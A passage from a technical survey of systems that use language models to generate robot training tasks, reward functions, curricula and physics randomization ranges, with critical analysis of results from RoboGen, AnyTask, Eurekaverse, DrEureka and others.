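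RoboGen runs each sub-task eight times and starts the next one from the best end state. This helps with steps like opening the microwave door, for which RoboGen reports a success rate of 0.25. If the eight runs were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one succeeded. However, the generated reward determines which end state is best, so a reward given mostly for touching the door could select a run that leaves it shut. Each later sub-task is also trained from a single favourable starting state, so the result is closer to one good recording of the whole task than to a controller that could repeat it reliably.

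### RoboGen's own results

RoboGen reports an average success rate of 0.774 over 69 tasks. That figure measures how well the robot learns when the generated training signal is correct, because tasks with incorrect signals were excluded. RoboGen also reports 19 failures among 155 generated tasks, or 12%. If the other 88% are sound and succeed 77% of the time, the overall rate is about 68%. Hua and colleagues measured lower rates for RoboGen in their comparison with GenSim2, though on their own selection of tasks.

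To test the choice of learning method, RoboGen used reinforcement learning for every step of 12 tasks. Success dropped sharply, because a policy that starts with random movements seldom grasps a handle. The experiment is good evidence for planning the grasps, but weaker evidence that a language model should choose the method, since a fixed rule, such as planning every grasp and learning everything else, might have done just as well.

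Some simplifications make the tasks easier than they sound. The arm has a suction gripper that sticks to whatever surface it touches, so the robot never has to fit fingers around a handle or the rim of a bowl. The policies also receive exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images. RoboGen did not test the policies on a real robot.

RoboGen also reports that its tasks are more varied than those in human-made benchmarks, judging by the wording of the task descriptions and pictures of the scenes. Later measurements by other groups only partly support this.

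### AnyTask: three ways to get a demonstration

In *ANYTASK*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated a similar chain but intended the results for a real robot. A person supplies a family of tasks, such as pick-and-place, along with the robot's specifications and the limits of its workspace. The system then either samples objects and asks a language model for a task that uses them, or asks the model which objects would suit the task and looks them up. A vision-language model has already used rendered pictures to label every object and its parts with properties including colour, material and size.

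For each task, the language model writes five functions:

- a success check
- a reset function, which places the objects at random
- a list of the quantities that a reinforcement learning policy can observe
- a first reward function
- a scripted policy that should solve the task

The model writes the success check first and uses it when writing the other four. It also has to reword the task description to match the check, including any numbers. This should make mismatches like the one in ManiSkill's drawer file rarer.

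The reworded description and the code can agree and still both be wrong. One task was to place some marbles next to a skillet lid. The generated check requires the marbles to be within 15 centimetres of the lid, less than 10 centimetres above or below it, and out of the gripper. Marbles dropped on top of the lid would pass. The reworded description contains the same limits, so comparing it with the code would not reveal the problem.

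A published reward for putting a softball on a clamp has a different fault. At each step, it gives 10,000 points if the ball is above the clamp and close to its centre, plus 100 whenever the gripper is holding the ball. As long as the attempt continues, the robot gets more reward by holding the ball over the clamp than by letting go.

Getting the code to run was less of a problem. With o3-mini, 84% of the programs ran, and a prompt that warned about common errors raised this to 96%. Gong and colleagues wrote those warnings after studying failures in the same set of tests, so the rate on new tasks could be lower. Most errors were in the reset function, which has to place objects without overlaps.

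Where RoboGen has GPT-4 pick a method in advance, AnyTask has three agents that produce demonstrations in different ways:

- The planning agent writes a program out of ready-made skills such as "move to" and "close gripper". It runs the program many times in parallel, and a vision-language model watches the videos and suggests corrections.
- The reinforcement learning agent is a version of Eureka. It starts many of its training attempts with the gripper already in a promising position on the object, so the policy doesn't have to find the object first.
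- The hybrid agent plans the path to the object and then calls a skill trained by reinforcement learning. A plain success check serves as the reward.

The next table shows the share of tasks each agent solved. A task counts as solved if more than 10% of attempts succeed. This threshold is low, but it is sensible for collecting data because the system can discard the failed attempts.

| | Lifting | Pushing | Stacking | Pick and place | Drawer |
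|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, first program | 58% | 30% | 26% | 66% | 0% |
| Planning, after corrections | 81% | 54% | 44% | 76% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 60% | 33% | 73% | 17% |
| Hybrid | 35% | – | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| At least one agent | 90% | 70% | 54% | 87% | 33% |

Running all three agents raised the share of tasks solved by about ten percentage points over the best single agent in every task family except drawers. For example, only the reinforcement learning agent learned to pick up a bleach bottle, which the gripper can hold from just one angle. The hybrid agent completed a stacking task in which the robot had to knock one object over before putting the other on top.

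Drawer tasks remained difficult. In a separate test with 30 tasks per family, starting with the gripper in position raised the average share of solved tasks from 37% with ordinary Eureka to 57%, but lowered the share on drawers from 50% to 17%. Ordinary Eureka's 50% was higher than the share of drawer tasks that AnyTask's three agents together solved in the main test.

### From demonstrations to a real robot

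A solved task is only useful here if another policy can learn from the recordings. Gong and colleagues trained a separate policy on each task by imitation, with a point cloud as input, and tested it in simulation on new object positions:

| Source of the demonstrations | Lifting | Pick and place | Pushing | Stacking | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 42.0% | 40.7% | 29.3% | 2.0% | – |
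| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | – | 19.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Hybrid | 9.4% | 0.8% | – | 0% | 29.1% |

On lifting and pick-and-place, planned demonstrations were far easier to imitate than recordings of the reinforcement learning agent. The agent solved 69% of lifting tasks, but policies trained on its recordings lifted the object less than 5% of the time. In pick-and-place, the agent often pushed the object to the target without picking it up, which satisfied the generated code but was no use for teaching a policy to pick things up. The number of tasks an agent solves is therefore a poor guide to how useful its recordings are as training data.

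For the real-robot test, Gong and colleagues generated eight tasks, from lifting a banana to opening a drawer and putting a strawberry inside. The planning agent recorded 1,000 demonstrations of each. Generating 500 demonstrations of 11 seconds each took about 36 minutes on one modest GPU. The system saves time by first running the attempts without rendering images, then rendering only the successful ones.

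The policies trained only on this simulated data. Four depth cameras recorded the real table, and the simulated point clouds included small shifts and stray points to imitate the cameras' errors. Over 30 attempts per task, with objects in random positions, the robot succeeded 44% of the time on average.

This is an advance on RoboGen, although GenSim2's simulation-only policies did about as well on other tasks with a tenth as many demonstrations per task. People still helped at the hardest point by scanning the real drawer with a phone, building its joints by hand, and giving the planning agent a ready-made skill for opening it.

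### ReGen: working back from a behaviour

RoboGen and AnyTask have to find a new solution for every task they invent. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from a behaviour the robot can already perform and asking a language model for possible reasons behind it. The same behaviour can then be used in many scenes. For example, a car that stops abruptly might be making way for an ambulance, or a pedestrian might have stepped into the road.

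The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o proposes events that could have caused the behaviour, and then rejects implausible ones. A pedestrian in another city cannot make a car stop.
2. It adds the objects each event needs and their properties, such as an ambulance with its siren on. If the simulator has no suitable object, the program drops the event. A falling tree fails for this reason, because the driving simulator's list contains no tree that can fall.
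3. It converts the story into an ordered series of conditions that code can check. The ambulance approaches from behind, the car brakes and stops, and the ambulance passes.
4. A constraint solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of rules, finds starting positions and speeds that make the story happen in that order.

The last step suits the language model's strengths because the solver sets the exact coordinates. In tests, GPT-4o identified plausible causes of a driving behaviour with 98% accuracy, but plausible vehicle locations with only 81%.

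Nguyen and colleagues report that 80% of the driving scenarios and 78% of the manipulation scenarios were feasible, but their scenario-by-scenario lists show 23 of 30 (77%) for driving and 34 of 50 (68%) for manipulation. A scenario counted as feasible if the program could set up the scene, whether or not a robot succeeded in it.

Driving scenarios mostly failed because the conditions were too strict. In one, a box falls off a truck and the car behind stops, but the generated conditions also required the truck to leave the scene exactly when the car stopped. In manipulation, the usual problem was putting things inside furniture. All three scenarios that involved pulling out a drawer failed, as did all four in which the robot opened a table's doors.

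For the manipulation experiments, Nguyen and colleagues took ten reward functions from RoboGen and turned them into 38 environments. "Open the door" became opening it to air the room, let a guest out or let a pet in. The pet stays outside the door, and the frozen vegetables under the running tap do not thaw because the simulator does not model temperature. The arm makes the same movement each time, so these environments mostly add new reasons to use a skill rather than new skills, although the extra objects may force the arm to cope with a more crowded scene.

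That limits what ReGen's diversity result can show, because a description that mentions a pet differs from one that mentions a parcel even if the robot's job is identical. On a scale where higher means more varied, the descriptions of ReGen's 38 environments scored 0.656, against 0.554 for the ten RoboGen tasks they came from. RoboGen's full set of manipulation tasks scored 0.579 on the same scale and RLBench, a human-made benchmark, scored 0.582, so RoboGen had no advantage. Gong and colleagues instead measured repeated wording, where lower is better, and RoboGen scored better than RLBench, 0.494 to 0.590.

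The case for using ReGen is stronger for testing self-driving cars, where other road users move and a new cause changes what the car should do. On a collision benchmark, obstacles met while turning caused a crash 83% of the time in ReGen's scenarios and 70% of the time in those from ChatScene, an earlier generator. In the other three kinds of scenario, the two generators' crash rates differed by no more than two percentage points. A person had to convert ReGen's scenes into the benchmark's format.

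### How much to leave to the language model

Of these systems, RoboGen lets the language model propose tasks most freely, so it also produces tasks that the simulator or the robot cannot support. AnyTask has a person choose the family of tasks first. *SimFoundry* (2026) instead rebuilds a real scene in simulation, then gives a vision-language model a picture of it, a list of the objects the robot can handle, and limits such as how wide the gripper opens. Every proposed task must also change something in the scene, which rules out tasks that are already complete at the start. These constraints sacrifice some variety, but they remove many impossible tasks before any compute is used on them.

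Gong and colleagues prefer code as the output format because it is less ambiguous than plain language and more flexible than a configuration file. *Pipette* (2026), a simulator for laboratory robots, instead stores each task as a record with fixed fields: the scene, the robot's starting state, the instruction, the target object, the constraints and the success criterion. A language model drafts the entries, and a person then checks the file paths, camera settings, success thresholds and scoring code by replaying the task. With fixed fields, the person knows where to look for an error such as a threshold that counts marbles on top of a lid as marbles next to it. That seems worth the loss of flexibility for a laboratory with a few dozen procedures that must be right, but free-form code is more practical for hundreds of throwaway training tasks.

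Evidence from RoboGen and AnyTask favors planning for reaching and gripping, and a trained policy for tasks where the robot has to stay in contact with something that moves. Recent systems keep several solvers available. *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026) splits a task into small steps and can solve them with a motion planner, a trained policy or a custom script, among other tools. In *DemoFoundry* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra rebuilds a scene from an image and writes a program for the task, using tools for grasping and motion planning. If the program fails in trial runs, the agent corrects it. The program looks up the objects' positions each time it runs, so it can produce demonstrations for many layouts.

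Trial runs also help with the weakness of the original RoboGen chain, in which each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *EmbodiedStudio*, found that generated scenes often look right but don't support the intended task or stay stable once the physics starts, and that scoring programs often fail to implement the conditions they should test. Their system writes the scene, the task, the robot's behaviour and the scoring program together, and revises them using feedback from the simulator and a separate review. In the microwave example, if the bowl didn't fit, this system could replace it with a smaller one, whereas RoboGen would train a policy that could never succeed.

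## Building a curriculum of training environments

GenSim and RoboGen write tasks without information about what the policy can already do, which can waste a lot of training. If a robot falls at the first obstacle on every attempt, or clears the whole course every time, all its attempts earn about the same reward and the algorithm has little to learn from. As the policy improves, more environments in a fixed set become too easy, while the hardest ones may remain too hard. The policy may also overfit, learning the quirks of those environments instead of a general skill.

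The usual remedy is a curriculum, which people often design manually. Ma and colleagues, for example, had a simulated hand learn to turn a pen before learning to spin it. Language models can now write curricula too.

### Finding environments at the right level

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced unsupervised environment design, a general method for automating this in which a "teacher" program proposes environments and a "student" policy trains in them. The teacher in that work looks for environments with high regret, meaning the student's return falls far short of the best possible return. That best return is usually unknown, so the method trains a second student and compares the two students' returns.

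*No Regrets* (2024) found that common estimates of regret track the student's success rate, and replaced them with a simpler measure called learnability:

`learnability = p · (1 − p)`

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in the environment. It is 0 if the policy always or never succeeds, 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. *Kinetix* (2024) explains that a teacher using this score therefore avoids both impossible environments and mastered ones.

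An environment can score high even when there is nothing to learn. If success depends on a coin flip, p stays near 0.5 throughout training. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, suggest also measuring learning progress, the rate at which p changes, which would be zero in this case.

A language model can write a program that builds a new kind of course, whereas most earlier teachers could only adjust a short list of numbers, such as the height of a stair.

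### Eurekaverse: rewriting obstacle courses

In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present Eurekaverse, a system they tested on parkour. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about 65 centimetres long and 40 tall, has to climb, jump and balance to get through an obstacle course.

Each course is a Python function that takes a difficulty between 0 and 1 and returns a height map of the ground and eight goals for the robot to reach in order. The map covers 12 by 4 metres in 5-centimetre squares. In the example Liang and colleagues put in the prompt, the robot jumps between platforms over a pit, and the gaps grow from 10 to 80 centimetres as the difficulty rises.

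The policy first learns a simple walk. After that, Eurekaverse works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o writes a first batch of courses from a description of the task and the example.
2. A script rejects programs that crash, courses more than 3 metres high, and courses with a height difference of more than 0.8 metres between goals. It also repairs small faults, such as a goal outside the course.
3. Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own ten courses.
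4. Every policy attempts the courses from all eight sets and all earlier rounds. This favours a policy that copes with courses it did not train on.
5. GPT-4o rewrites the courses that produced the best policy. It does this eight times, which gives eight new sets.
6. Eight new training runs continue from the best policy. A quarter of the time, a run starts from the runner-up instead, in case the ranking was wrong.

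For each rewrite, GPT-4o receives the old course's code, descriptions of earlier courses, and training statistics such as the number of goals reached and how often the robot's feet came too close to an edge. It is instructed to make the course harder if the policy reached more than 80% of the goals and easier if it reached less than 20%. Otherwise, it should keep the difficulty the same and change the obstacles.

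Each training run contains a second curriculum. A simulated robot that reaches seven of the eight goals moves to a higher difficulty of the same course, and one that reaches three or fewer moves down. At first, Liang and colleagues also brought back older courses on which the policy had made the most progress. They dropped this step after finding that better settings for the promotion rule made it unnecessary.

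Just over half of GPT-4o's courses passed the check in step 2. One published program has two faults. It builds seven ramps, each 1 metre long at the lowest difficulty and 3 metres at the highest, so the hardest version needs 21 metres on a 12-metre course. Above a difficulty of about 0.2, the code runs off the end of the height map and crashes. The ramps also don't join up, because each upward ramp ends in a sudden drop as high as the ramp.

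### The parkour results

Liang and colleagues tested the policies on 20 simulated courses that GPT-4o never saw, each at ten difficulty levels. After five rounds, the Eurekaverse policy reached an average of nearly two more of the eight goals than a policy trained on human-designed courses. It performed nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses. One run took about 24 hours on eight A6000 GPUs and cost about $15 in model calls.

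The policy trained on human-designed courses learned quickly and then levelled off, while the Eurekaverse policy started more slowly and kept improving. Training on random ramps and boxes produced no improvement at all. Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

| Variant | What happened |
|---|---|
| No feedback: always ask for harder courses | Kept pace in the first rounds, then got worse |
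| First batch of courses only | Levelled off below the full method |
| Last batch of courses only | Levelled off below the full method |
| Varied courses, not adapted to the policy | Levelled off below the full method |

The first variant is the most informative because its courses still got harder and it lacked only the information about the policy. The other three each trained one policy, whereas Eurekaverse trained eight at a time and kept the best, so part of its lead over them may come from selection.

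For the real robot, a second policy learned to imitate the first using images from a simulated depth camera. The Go1 then jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high, walked up a 30-degree ramp and finished a staircase. The policy trained on human-designed courses generally did worse, and Liang and colleagues stopped its ramp trials early because it damaged the robot.

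### CurricuLLM: a sequence of sub-tasks

Eurekaverse changes the terrain but keeps the same reward. *CurricuLLM* (Ryu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4-turbo to break one hard task into at most five easier ones. If the task is for a humanoid to run at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, the model might have it learn to balance first and then to walk at up to 1 metre per second.

For each sub-task, the model writes up to five versions of the reward and, where the simulator allows it, the range of goals or commands. Each version is used to continue training the policy from the previous sub-task. The model then uses statistics about how the resulting policies moved to pick the one that best fits the description, so nobody has to write a fitness function for each sub-task. To reduce forgetting, the prompt includes the earlier rewards and an instruction to keep some weight on them.

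In simulation, CurricuLLM matched or beat the baselines at pushing and sliding a block, and did best at steering a four-legged "ant" through a maze. Its advantage in the maze is somewhat inflated because the single-pass baseline's published reward gives points only for reaching the goal, which left that baseline almost nothing to learn from. Success also varied a lot with the quality of the curriculum.

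The humanoid results were:

| | Speed error (m/s) | Early falls |
|---|---|---|
| CurricuLLM | 0.46 ± 0.38 | 8.8% |
| Single-pass reward | 1.13 ± 0.57 | 28.6% |
| Human-written reward | 0.41 ± 0.10 | 7.3% |

On average, CurricuLLM performed nearly as well as the human-written reward, but much less consistently. Ryu and colleagues also helped it by adding their own reward terms for smooth, safe movement. The real humanoid followed walking commands accurately at up to 1 metre per second, the limit the hardware allowed.

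The main weakness is that the model fixes the sequence before training starts. Each sub-task gets the same amount of training, and the next one begins whether or not the policy has learned the one before it.

### OMNI-EPIC: tasks that are new enough to be worth learning

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) gave the model no final task. They wanted an endless supply of tasks, each slightly beyond what the robot could already do. Learnability alone is a poor guide for choosing these tasks, because a generator could endlessly produce ball-kicking tasks that differ only by a few centimetres in the position of the goal. *OMNI* (2023), which *OMNI-EPIC* extends, therefore used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting.

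OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of solved and failed tasks. The language model reads several similar ones and proposes a new task, then writes the environment, the reward and the success check as code. In a second prompt, the model compares the proposal with the most similar archived tasks and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. Training starts from the policy for the most similar solved task. If the policy fails, the model revises the environment or the reward, and after several failures the task enters the archive as failed.

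In one published run, a simple wheeled robot that could only drive, turn and jump learned 16 tasks and failed at six. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the model combined the two in a new task, which the robot also learned. These counts depend on generated success checks, which agreed with human viewers 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

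The run also shows that such a curriculum can leave out a skill the robot fails to learn. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing. This keeps the tasks learnable, but it would be a problem for someone who needed a robot to push boxes. OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate policy for each task, so it provides no evidence that the tasks would together produce one more capable robot.

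Mitsides and colleagues, two of whom worked on OMNI-EPIC, returned to a fixed goal with DiCode, which they tested on the survival game Craftax rather than on a robot. The language model writes easier versions of the game, for example with useful tools already in the player's inventory, and removes the help as the player improves. DiCode's average score was 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best baseline. When the model had no information about the player's performance, the score was 41.1, so the generated levels alone gave no advantage over that baseline. When the model could choose each level's goal but not change the world, the score was 42.8.

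### Aiming new environments at a policy's failures

A success rate does not tell the model where on a course the robot fell. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, the strongest recent successor to Eurekaverse, supply this information and also search over several possible curricula:

1. A tree search similar to RF-Agent's picks a saved policy to improve.
2. The policy makes 512 attempts at each of a fixed set of validation terrains, and the program finds the point where it most often stops.
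3. The language model receives that location, the cause of the failure, the robot's tilt, pictures, and a height map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres.
4. It writes one terrain that reproduces the failure, one that varies it, and one that combines both.
5. The policy trains half on these and half on older terrains from the same branch of the tree, so that it does not forget them.
6. To estimate how promising the new policy is, the program continues training it in three separate trials of two rounds each, then discards the results and keeps only the average score.

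The last step is expensive, but it can reveal a terrain whose benefit appears only later.

Parameswaran and colleagues tested the policies in simulated copies of two real sites, one full of debris and one with exposed beams. They re-ran Eurekaverse with Claude Opus 4.8 and added a version that also saw the validation terrains. Extreme Parkour is the human-designed curriculum that Eurekaverse had beaten in 2024. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the end of the route, leaving out three further debris routes, on which FCTS also did best:

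| Route | Extreme Parkour | Eurekaverse | Eurekaverse with validation terrains | FCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 29.8 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| Debris, medium | 23.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 85.8 |
| Debris, hard | 11.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 44.7 |
| Debris, very hard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Beams, medium | 0.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Beams, hard | 10.9 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 27.7 |

FCTS does much better than the baselines on debris, but its results on beams are mixed. The comparison favours FCTS in one respect, because Parameswaran and colleagues tried all of its saved policies on the target site and reported the best one. They don't describe doing this for the baselines. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the failure reports from that of the tree search. A real Spot robot crossed a pallet, a block and a flight of stairs with an FCTS policy, but the paper reports no success rate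 for these trials.

Eurekaverse had no clear advantage over the human-designed curriculum on debris. Its courses were mostly tidy platforms and ramps, and the skills learned on them apparently did not carry over.

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that search a house for an object. A language model compares successful and failed searches and proposes a measurable cause, such as how much of the route the robot must travel before the object comes into view. If the data support that cause, the system builds houses with that difficulty and keeps those in which the policy succeeds in two or three of five trial runs. This is a rough filter for learnability, because a house that the policy solves half the time passes 62.5% of the time, and one that it solves a fifth of the time still passes 26% of the time. Training on the selected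 houses worked better than training on random or merely hard ones.

In *RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 agents choose practice tasks and revise the software around a ready-made robot controller, whose weights stay fixed. The agents also revise how they choose the tasks. Success on one set of unfamiliar tasks rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, compared with 60.5% for the controller alone. These figures come from one run of the whole system, so the contribution of the practice tasks is unknown.

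### How much an easy start explains

A curriculum may help simply because it includes easy environments. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. None used a language model. For the Go1, three of the results were:

| Training terrain | Success on mild random terrain | Success on held-out terrain |
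|---|---|---|
| Random, full range of difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, always easy | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3% | 45.8% |

On mild terrain, the whole improvement came from easy training. Adapting the difficulty improved results further on harder random terrain and on kinds of terrain the robot had not trained on. The simple promotion rule in the last row was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, more often than any other method, including much more elaborate teachers.

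This rule closely resembles the one in Eurekaverse. Liang and colleagues also used it for their human-designed courses, so an easy start probably does not explain Eurekaverse's lead. But the rule takes almost no effort to use, so anyone proposing a language-model curriculum should compare it with this rule.

### Signs of trouble in the training curves

Most problems with a curriculum show up if someone plots success on the generated environments next to success on a fixed set of target tasks:

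| Problem | What the curves look like | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible environment | Success stays at zero, even at the lowest difficulty | Simplify or discard it |
| Environment too easy | Success is near 100% almost at once, and the target score stays flat | Make it harder or replace it |
| Drift from the target skill | Success on generated environments holds steady or rises, while the target score stalls or falls | Keep part of the training on the target |
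| Outcome depends on chance | Success stays near 50% and never changes | Select by learning progress |
| Forgetting | Success on older environments falls | Mix older environments back in |

A curve that stays flat at zero can also mean that the environment is solvable but too hard for now, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether the environment is solvable.

Drift is the easiest to miss because the training curve looks healthy. *Towards Agentic Robots* warns that a curriculum tuned to the learner's own success can become easier without improving the intended skill. In DiCode, success on the generated levels stayed near 50% throughout, as intended, but it would have looked the same if the agent had stopped learning from them. Mitsides and colleagues always spent 20% of the training steps on the full game, and the rising score there was the evidence of progress.

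The target set should include kinds of environment that the generator does not produce. Gilewicz and colleagues tested five robots, and for three of them the curriculum that performed best on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain.

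## Choosing physical variation for transfer to a real robot

Eurekaverse and similar systems vary the terrain a robot practises on. A policy for a physical robot usually needs variation in the physics too, because no simulator gets friction, mass and motor behaviour exactly right. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) gives several causes for the mismatch: the simulated robot may be a crude copy of the real one, real surroundings may vary too much to model, and simulators often get contact forces and soft materials wrong.

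A policy trained with one fixed set of physical values can come to depend on them. If all the simulated drawers slide equally easily, the policy may learn to pull just hard enough to open them, and fail on a real drawer with a stiffer rail. Domain randomization is meant to prevent this.

The designer must choose which parameters to vary and how widely. Wide ranges can make the task too hard to learn, but narrow ones may leave out the real conditions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) describes policies that perform worse when a heavy payload or a slippery floor falls outside the training ranges.

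This adds a second unknown to the reward design problem:

`max over T, R of F_real( A(M, T, R) )`

R is the reward function, T is the set of physical conditions that the simulator M draws from, and A is the training procedure. F_real, the policy's score on the physical robot, cannot be computed in simulation.

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose both R and T. In their main test, a Unitree Go1, the same model of four-legged robot as in the parkour experiments, had to move forward at 2 metres per second.

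### Asking for a safe reward

DrEureka first runs a Eureka reward search with a longer task description. The plain description specifies only a speed of 2 metres per second. The longer one adds that the policy will run on a real robot, so the robot should be steady, keep its torso level and about 0.34 metres high, move its legs smoothly and stay away from its joint limits.

The final reward multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, each at most 1. A robot whose torso hangs 20 centimetres too low loses 63% of its reward, however well it matches the target speed. If any joint passes its limit, the reward is zero. The reward that GPT-4 wrote without the safety instruction is a sum of terms for speed, smooth actions and slow rotation, with no term for height or posture.

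Ma and colleagues trained policies on both rewards, without domain randomization:

| | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without it | 1.83 | 0 |

The second policy was faster in simulation, but it made the robot drag three feet and a hip along the ground. When the policy was run on the real robot, the robot fell face-first at the starting line.

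The fitness function F would not have detected this, because it depends only on the forward speed v. At each step, F is `exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)`. At the average speeds in the table, F is about 0.89 per step for the policy that fell over and 0.70 for the one that walked. The search still picks rewards by F, so safety depends on how GPT-4 responds to the wording of the prompt.

The person writing the prompt also has to know what to specify. A person supplied the torso height of 0.34 metres, and for a later task the prompt even includes a suggested scale for the penalty on motor torque.

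### From search values to a final range

In the second step, a script runs the policy from the first step in simulation with one physical parameter changed and the others at their defaults. If the policy still performs well enough, the changed value counts as feasible. The lowest and highest feasible values become the bounds for that parameter. This step does not involve a language model, and it takes little compute because it requires no training.

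In the third step, GPT-4 receives the bounds, chooses which parameters to vary and sets a range for each within its bounds. According to the prompt, the ranges need not cover most of the bounds, and more variation makes the task harder to learn. GPT-4 writes 16 of these configurations independently, and PPO trains policies with each.

Gravity is a good example to follow through these steps. The simulator adds an offset to each of gravity's three components, which are normally 0, 0 and −9.8 metres per second squared. A sideways offset has roughly the same effect as a slope.

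| Stage | Offset | Slope with the same sideways pull |
|---|---|---|
| Search values | −10 to 10 | up to 46° |
| Measured bounds | −1 to 1 | up to 6° |
| GPT-4's range in a published example | −0.2 to 0.2 | up to 1° |

The upward offset at the edge of the search values cancels gravity completely, so training with it would be pointless. GPT-4's output described its final range as "small tweaks to represent minor slopes."

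In the same example, GPT-4 chose to vary all 13 parameters. Most of its ranges were about half as wide as the bounds, and all were between 20% and 67% as wide.

The bounds don't account for combinations of parameters, because the script changes only one at a time. For example, the robot may manage a heavy load or weak motors, but not both. For friction, the bounds covered the full range of search values, 0 to 10, so they didn't help GPT-4 choose a range. GPT-4 chose the narrower range of 0.5 to 5 on its own, to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt.

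### Results on the real quadruped

Ma and colleagues ran the policies on a five-metre indoor track. All the rows below "DrEureka, best of 16" change only how the physical ranges were chosen:

| | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka, no randomization | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |
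| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| The full measured bounds | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Random sampling within the bounds | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 without the bounds | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy search within the bounds | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 |

The comparison with the human design gives DrEureka some advantage, because the human-designed policy learned to follow a range of speed commands, whereas GPT-4's reward targets exactly 2 metres per second. Ma and colleagues consider the ranking less important than the finding that the generated design works on a real robot.

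Most of the gain in speed seems to come from the physical ranges. With the human-designed ranges, the robot trained on GPT-4's reward was barely faster than the one trained on the human reward, averaging 1.35 against 1.32. Replacing those ranges with GPT-4's raised the average to 1.66.

The measured bounds mattered most. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that they counted as zero, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. The average speed of 0.09 metres per second comes from the one remaining policy, which walked at about 1.4. Giving GPT-4 the raw search values instead of the bounds was no better and again produced 15 dangerous policies. Even using the full width of the bounds, with no language model, gave an average of 1.43 metres per second.

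GPT-4's narrower ranges added another 0.23 metres per second on average. They probably also put less strain on the motors, since policies trained on the full bounds exerted more torque at the hips. But the poor result for random sampling does not prove that choosing good ranges takes physical knowledge. A random range can leave out the robot's true value, a mistake a sensible rule would avoid. GPT-4's ranges were mostly about half as wide as the bounds, so a rule that takes the middle half of each full range would have been a useful comparison.

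Cross-entropy search is a numerical method that uses results from the real robot. It tries four configurations in each of four rounds, 16 in all, and moves the search towards the best ones after each round. It took 10 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, took 20 hours and reached 1.28. Both methods had very few trials for choosing 26 numbers, two limits for each of 13 parameters. The results support using a language model when real trials are scarce, but a numerical search might catch up with more trials.

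### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

The human-designed ranges for the Go1 are in a public code repository, so GPT-4 might have memorised them. Ma and colleagues argue that it had not, because it nearly always failed to write sensible ranges when given the parameters' names without the bounds.

This is reasonable but inconclusive evidence against simple copying. Ma and colleagues had added four parameters that the public code does not vary: joint stiffness, damping, friction and inertia. GPT-4 could have remembered every published range and still ruined the policy with a bad guess for one of these four. The test also concerns only the ranges, so it does not show whether GPT-4 had seen the human-written reward.

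### A cube and a yoga ball

The second task was to turn a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds. The policy received only the hand's joint angles, so it had no direct measurement of the cube. With the human design, the cube turned 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39, about one and a half turns. That best result is nearly three times the rotation of the human design, or 190% more, though the paper's introduction describes it as nearly 300% more.

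The average DrEureka policy was also less secure, holding the cube for 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy and DrEureka's best one never dropped it. Part of the difference in rotation comes from the rewards. The human-designed reward gives no extra credit for turning faster than 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, while GPT-4's reward continues to increase at higher speeds.

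The measured bounds mattered less here because, for most parameters, they were the same as the search values, which people had already made much narrower than for the quadruped. The cube's centre of mass could move by at most one centimetre, whereas the search for the Go1 went up to ten metres. The prompt also gave the real cube's weight, 46 grams, and GPT-4 chose a range of 40 to 50 grams.

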